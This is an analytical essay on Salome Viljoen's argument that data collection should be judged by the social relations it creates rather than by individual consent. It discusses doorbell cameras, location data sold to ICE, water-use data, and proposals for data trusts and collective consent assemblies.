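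One of Viljoen's examples shows how people with the same legal position can face very different risks. Alice installs an Amazon Ring doorbell camera and joins an app that shares crime alerts with her neighbours and the local police. Beatrice, who is white, and Cara, who is Black, live nearby. The camera may protect both women's homes and may also film them, but Cara is more likely to suffer violence from a neighbour or a police officer as a result. In Europe, if the camera covered the street, both women would generally be data subjects with the same right to see the footage, but having that right would not narrow the gap between their risks.

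### Loyalty and limits on collection

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, the critics of notice and consent quoted earlier, argue in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021) that a company that invites people to trust it with their data should have to act in those people's best interests, whatever terms they accepted. Viljoen says in a footnote that such proposals need separate analysis, which she does not provide.

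A duty of loyalty to customers would protect outsiders when the two groups' interests coincide. The pregnancy app's users apply for jobs too, so a company loyal to them could not sell employers the means to spot pregnant applicants, which would also protect Becca. The duty would do much less for outsiders when interests diverge. Alice wants a camera that watches the whole street, and a company loyal to her would give her a good one. Adam wants the police to find gang members. A lawyer's loyalty to a client doesn't protect the other side, and outsiders would likewise need a separate duty owed to them.

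Some legislators have tried to limit data collection itself. Most American state privacy laws let a company collect whatever it needs for the purposes it announces, so the company largely sets its own limit. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act took effect in October 2025 and has applied to companies' processing since April 2026. It allows them to collect only what is reasonably necessary to provide a product or service the customer has requested. They may collect sensitive data, including health data, only when strictly necessary, and may not sell it even if the customer agrees.

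Such a rule can protect people who have no rights under it. If the company behind the pregnancy app may use its customers' health data only to provide the app, it cannot analyse that data for employers, so Becca is safer even though the company has no data about her. But the act exempts de-identified data, and the company would probably argue that its findings about users as a group are exempt.

The rule would protect Ben less. A platform for sharing pictures of tattoos needs the pictures, so collecting them would be lawful. The pictures are probably not sensitive data, and the act lets a company use non-sensitive data for an unrelated purpose if the customer consents, as Adam gladly would.

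## If consent does not make data collection legitimate, what does?

Viljoen would judge data collection by whether it creates or deepens unequal relations between people. A company can fail this test by exploiting the people whose data it collects, or by helping somebody dominate outsiders like Ben.

This idea of equality comes from political philosophers who ask how people relate to one another as well as how much each person has. One of them, Samuel Scheffler, holds that people relate as equals when each person's equally important interests limit their joint decisions to the same extent. Two flatmates with very different salaries can meet that test, as long as neither can make decisions about rent and noise without the other. Similarly, a society could share out all the money companies make from data and still fail the test if the police kept using the data to harass one group.

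### The doorbell and the phone

Alice's neighbours, Beatrice and Cara, had no say over her Ring doorbell camera. Viljoen thinks their complaints differ in kind, which their shared lack of consent cannot explain. Beatrice is harmed in the way outsiders often are by other people's deals. Cara faces a greater risk of violence than Beatrice because Cara is Black, and for her the camera adds to an existing racial hierarchy.

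The example is hypothetical, and Viljoen gives no figures on how often alerts lead to violence. A regulator applying her standard would need that kind of evidence, because cameras could make the street more dangerous for Cara, or they could record an officer mistreating her and make the next officer more careful.

When Viljoen wrote, Ring's app had video-sharing partnerships with more than 1,300 local police agencies. In January 2024 the company closed the tool through which police asked owners for footage, but it brought such requests back in 2025 with Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. In February 2026 it cancelled a planned link with Flock Safety, a maker of licence-plate cameras, after a public outcry. Owners like Alice can refuse the police requests, but Cara still has no say in the decision.

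Venntel's sale of location data to the immigration authorities is a real case of risk falling mainly on one group. ICE and Customs and Border Protection looked for phone activity in remote borderlands and treated it as a sign that the phone's owner was an undocumented immigrant. Viljoen stresses that a pattern of movement becomes oppressive when an agency uses it to define a group and then detains people who fit the definition; the pattern isn't oppressive in itself.

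In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission finalized an order that forbids Venntel and its parent company, Gravy Analytics, to sell sensitive location data, with exceptions for national security and some law enforcement. One of the commission's complaints was that the companies had not checked whether phone users had agreed. By Viljoen's standard, proof of agreement would not have made the sales to ICE acceptable, because the people who agreed were mostly not the people at risk. ICE has found other suppliers, including Penlink, which sold it access to a phone-tracking tool in 2025.

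### Does the argument prove too much?

Viljoen herself acknowledges that nearly every fact about one person reveals something about others. If each of these links gave those others a legal claim, a bookshop could hardly keep sales records without consulting everyone who likes the same novels as its customers.

Viljoen replies that the links are everywhere but most of them matter very little. She compares data about early pregnancy with data about "redheads who like cats", who have no history of being restricted because of those traits. Amy, who is in her first trimester, has the same reason to object whether an employer learns this from her fertility app or infers it from other women's data, as in Becca's case. Viljoen argues that the information is so sensitive because laws, employers and social customs have long used pregnancy to restrict what women may do, including whether they may end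 a pregnancy.

A ban on collecting pregnancy data would protect Amy, but it would also stop other women from using a fertility app they want. Viljoen therefore thinks some institution has to weigh these interests for the whole category of data, which no single user can do by giving consent.

This answers the crude version of the objection, but a regulator still can't permanently sort data into harmless and dangerous categories. Data about movement through a desert seemed as harmless as data about who likes cats until an agency found a use for it. Even red hair, Viljoen's example of a harmless category, could stand in for ancestry, because it is more common among people of Scottish and Irish descent. The regulator would have to examine how data is used as well as what category it belongs to, and look again whenever the uses changed.

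Some harms also fall on people who share no history of oppression. Suppose an insurer finds that people who shop late at night make more claims, and raises their premiums. Viljoen could call this exploitation if the new premiums were unfair, but she gives no test for when a price is unfair.

### Two ways to collect water data

Viljoen's fullest example concerns two imaginary bodies that collect identical data. Watercorp, a company, records every use of water in every home in a town, including filling a kettle and brushing teeth. The records reveal each household's daily routine. Watercorp could use them to help people save water, but it could also raise prices at the busiest hours, steer people towards a client's bottled drinks, or sell what it learns to insurers, creditors and employers. Waterorg, the public water authority in a place prone to drought, collects the same data to reduce consumption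 and to plan how to share out water as it grows scarce. Shortages and shut-offs are most likely in the driest and poorest districts, where more residents belong to minorities.

A lawyer who relied on consent would ask whether the households had agreed, whether the collector had respected their rights and perhaps whether it had paid them. Watercorp could pass this test with a clear contract and a discount on the bill, while Waterorg could fail it because a handful of residents said no. Most people would probably think Watercorp's scheme is worse, but these questions don't explain why. For Viljoen, the difference is who decides what the data is for. Waterorg's residents have a say in that through local government, and the constitution limits what the authority may do to any one of them, whereas Watercorp's customers can at best leave or ask for money.

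One resident, Cate, objects to Waterorg's plan because she expects it to lead to rules limiting her water use. Withholding her data would not help, since Waterorg can learn enough from similar households nearby and the rules will bind her anyway. To protect herself, she needs a say over the whole scheme.

But if many people withhold their data, Waterorg may ration water badly, and the poorest districts will suffer most. Residents of those districts also have an interest in Cate's data, and a right to refuse gives that interest no weight.

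Viljoen concludes that Waterorg may make the collection compulsory if the people affected have a real say in shaping the scheme and it serves a legitimate public purpose. In an interview with The Ideaspace, *Legal scholar Salome Viljoen on using data to create the positive conditions*, she suggests that if residents think they owe one another a fair response to the climate crisis, then perhaps they owe one another their water data. She bets that most would contribute willingly if somebody put it to them that way.

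The case for compulsion is weaker than it looks, because Waterorg needs to compel people like Cate to share their data only when so many people refuse, or those who refuse are so unusual, that the remaining data is misleading. It can be hard to tell when this happens. As Viljoen notes, health authorities wanted 60 per cent of the population to install COVID-19 tracing apps, but others argued that the apps worked with far fewer users. A water authority might need only a random sample of homes, or one meter for each street, and a sensible law would require it to try those options first.

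The example also gives the company most of the bad purposes and the authority only good ones. A private supplier under a strict licence might do less harm than a public authority that passed its readings to immigration officers. This is consistent with Viljoen's reasoning, since she judges data collection by its purpose and who has a say in it. She adds that some uses of water data could put the poorer districts at greater risk, and their residents would then share an interest in stopping the collection.

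Cate would keep some individual rights. Viljoen says in a footnote that people should have rights against anyone who singles them out or reidentifies them from data meant to show population-wide trends. They should also have rights over unique biometric identifiers, such as faceprints, when someone uses these to identify them. The first right would stop a Waterorg official from looking up when Cate showers. The second would apply to Clearview's faceprints but probably wouldn't help Ben, because the police can use the tattoo against him only if it isn't unique to Adam. Viljoen gives these rights as examples, so her full list may be longer, but it can't include a general right to refuse collection.

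### Who would run such a system?

Viljoen calls her proposal "data as a democratic medium". Institutions representing everyone affected would govern data about people as a collective resource. They could demand new kinds of data as well as restrict the old ones. In the Ideaspace interview, she complains that companies collect a great deal about her taste in shoes while nobody collects nearly enough about her water use. In the article, she adds that companies know far more about their customers and workers than those people know about the companies' supply chains or hiring practices. In *An Argument For Positive Political Theories of Data Governance*, Viljoen (2022) likewise argues that the law should let people make positive demands on privately held data as well as protect them from data collection.

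Many of the institutions she has in mind already exist. The US Census Bureau and other statistical agencies collect personal information on a huge scale, for limited purposes and under strict confidentiality. Legislators could give broader mandates to these agencies, or to public libraries and research agencies, and could require companies to give government statisticians access to private datasets under safeguards.

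Andrea Nahles, a former leader of Germany's Social Democrats, has proposed a national data trust. She compares technology companies to drug makers, whose patents expire. Under her plan, a company would have exclusive use of its data for a set number of years, after which a public trust or independent agency would manage it for the public good. Viljoen reports that Barcelona created a civic trust to run a "data commons", a pool of city data that it treats as belonging to residents in common.

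Other projects focus on workers. Labour activists have been building collectives that gather data on unpaid wages and breaches of safety law, so that unions can bargain over how employers use algorithms to manage staff. Abalobi, a South African platform, helps fishing communities see where their catch is sold, and fishing cooperatives decide together how to run the platform.

Private data trusts, which many reformers favour, often have the same gap as a union of data subjects. In the usual design, people pool their rights over their data, and trustees negotiate with companies on their behalf. The trustees would have no duty to consider Ben, who contributed nothing. A workers' collective could have the same gap if an employer used staff data to screen job applicants, who aren't members.

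A trust could try to represent the people on whom companies will use the data by reserving seats for them, but its founders couldn't know in advance who all of them would be. A city or national authority has the advantage of already answering to its residents, whether or not they supplied data, but it doesn't answer to people outside its borders.

### Can public institutions be trusted with the data?

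In most of Viljoen's worst cases, a government agency does some or all of the damage. The police detain Ben, and ICE arrests people it finds through Venntel. She replies in a footnote that most of the big American scandals over police technology involve companies selling surveillance products, so private profit plays a part too. This is only a partial answer, because an agency of an elected government wanted the data Venntel supplied, and ICE might not have had to buy it if a public authority had already held records of everyone's movements.

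Viljoen could reply better by citing statistical agencies, because the law forbids them to pass personal records to the police. But in 1942 the Census Bureau gave the army block-by-block counts of Japanese Americans, which helped the army round them up for internment. The counts named nobody, so a right against reidentification would not have stopped the Bureau from sharing them.

Viljoen accepts that any government serious about public welfare has to balance its need for information against the risk of oppression. She argues that leaving data with companies does not remove coercion. That is true, but it doesn't show that a public body would be less coercive. For people who trust neither, she suggests collectives outside government. She cites a Mozilla survey in which almost all respondents thought users would trust a collective of their peers more than themselves or the government. Their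 confidence is not surprising, because the respondents were organisations building such alternatives.

Democratic control could also work as designed and still fail the people most at risk. A majority of voters may approve of what ICE does, and undocumented immigrants can't vote. Viljoen could still condemn the policy, because a decision that gives no weight to the immigrants' interests fails Scheffler's test however many people vote for it. But then somebody has to overrule the majority. If judges have the final say, the proposal starts to depend on the kind of legal rights it was meant to supplement. Viljoen lists "special concern for certain minority interests" among the questions that democratic governance has to settle, but the article does not settle it.

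She also leaves open which public should decide. The choice seems easy for water, because a network of pipes serves a defined area. But Alice's street might vote for doorbell cameras and the city against them, while the company that designs the cameras sells them in many countries. The American Society of International Law, which held a roundtable on Viljoen's work in April 2022, described the regulation of technology companies as fragmented across and between jurisdictions. A company that can move data between countries may be able to choose the public whose rules suit it.

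A legislator who accepted Viljoen's whole argument would still have few rules to put in a bill. Kirk Nahra, a privacy lawyer who took part in the roundtable, suggests a possible source. In *Remarks by Kirk J. Nahra*, Nahra (2023) praises HIPAA's drafters for deciding in advance which uses of patients' information need no consent. They also wrote small special rules for certain national priorities. Nahra thinks this approach could work more widely, and warns that a single general privacy regime might lose these distinctions.

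The HIPAA rule shows that officials can decide which uses of data are acceptable without asking each person or holding a vote on each use. But it mainly covers insurers and health-care providers, so a fertility app usually falls outside it. It also protects the patients in the records but does little for other people when someone uses those records to draw conclusions about them.

Others propose new bodies to make such decisions. *From Clicks to Consensus*, by Kyi (2026), describes "collective consent assemblies" for situations where individual consent isn't feasible. It starts from a future in which these assemblies exist and works backwards to find out what they would require. One of its two test cases is consent to using data to train generative AI. *Governing AI means governing data* likewise treats citizen juries as one way to give a voice to people affected by data systems.

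Like a trust, an assembly would face the question of who can be a member. If only users of a tattoo platform could join, Ben would be excluded, even though Adam might get a seat. Choosing members by lot from the whole population would give Ben a chance of a seat, but people with his tattoo would almost always be a small minority of the members.
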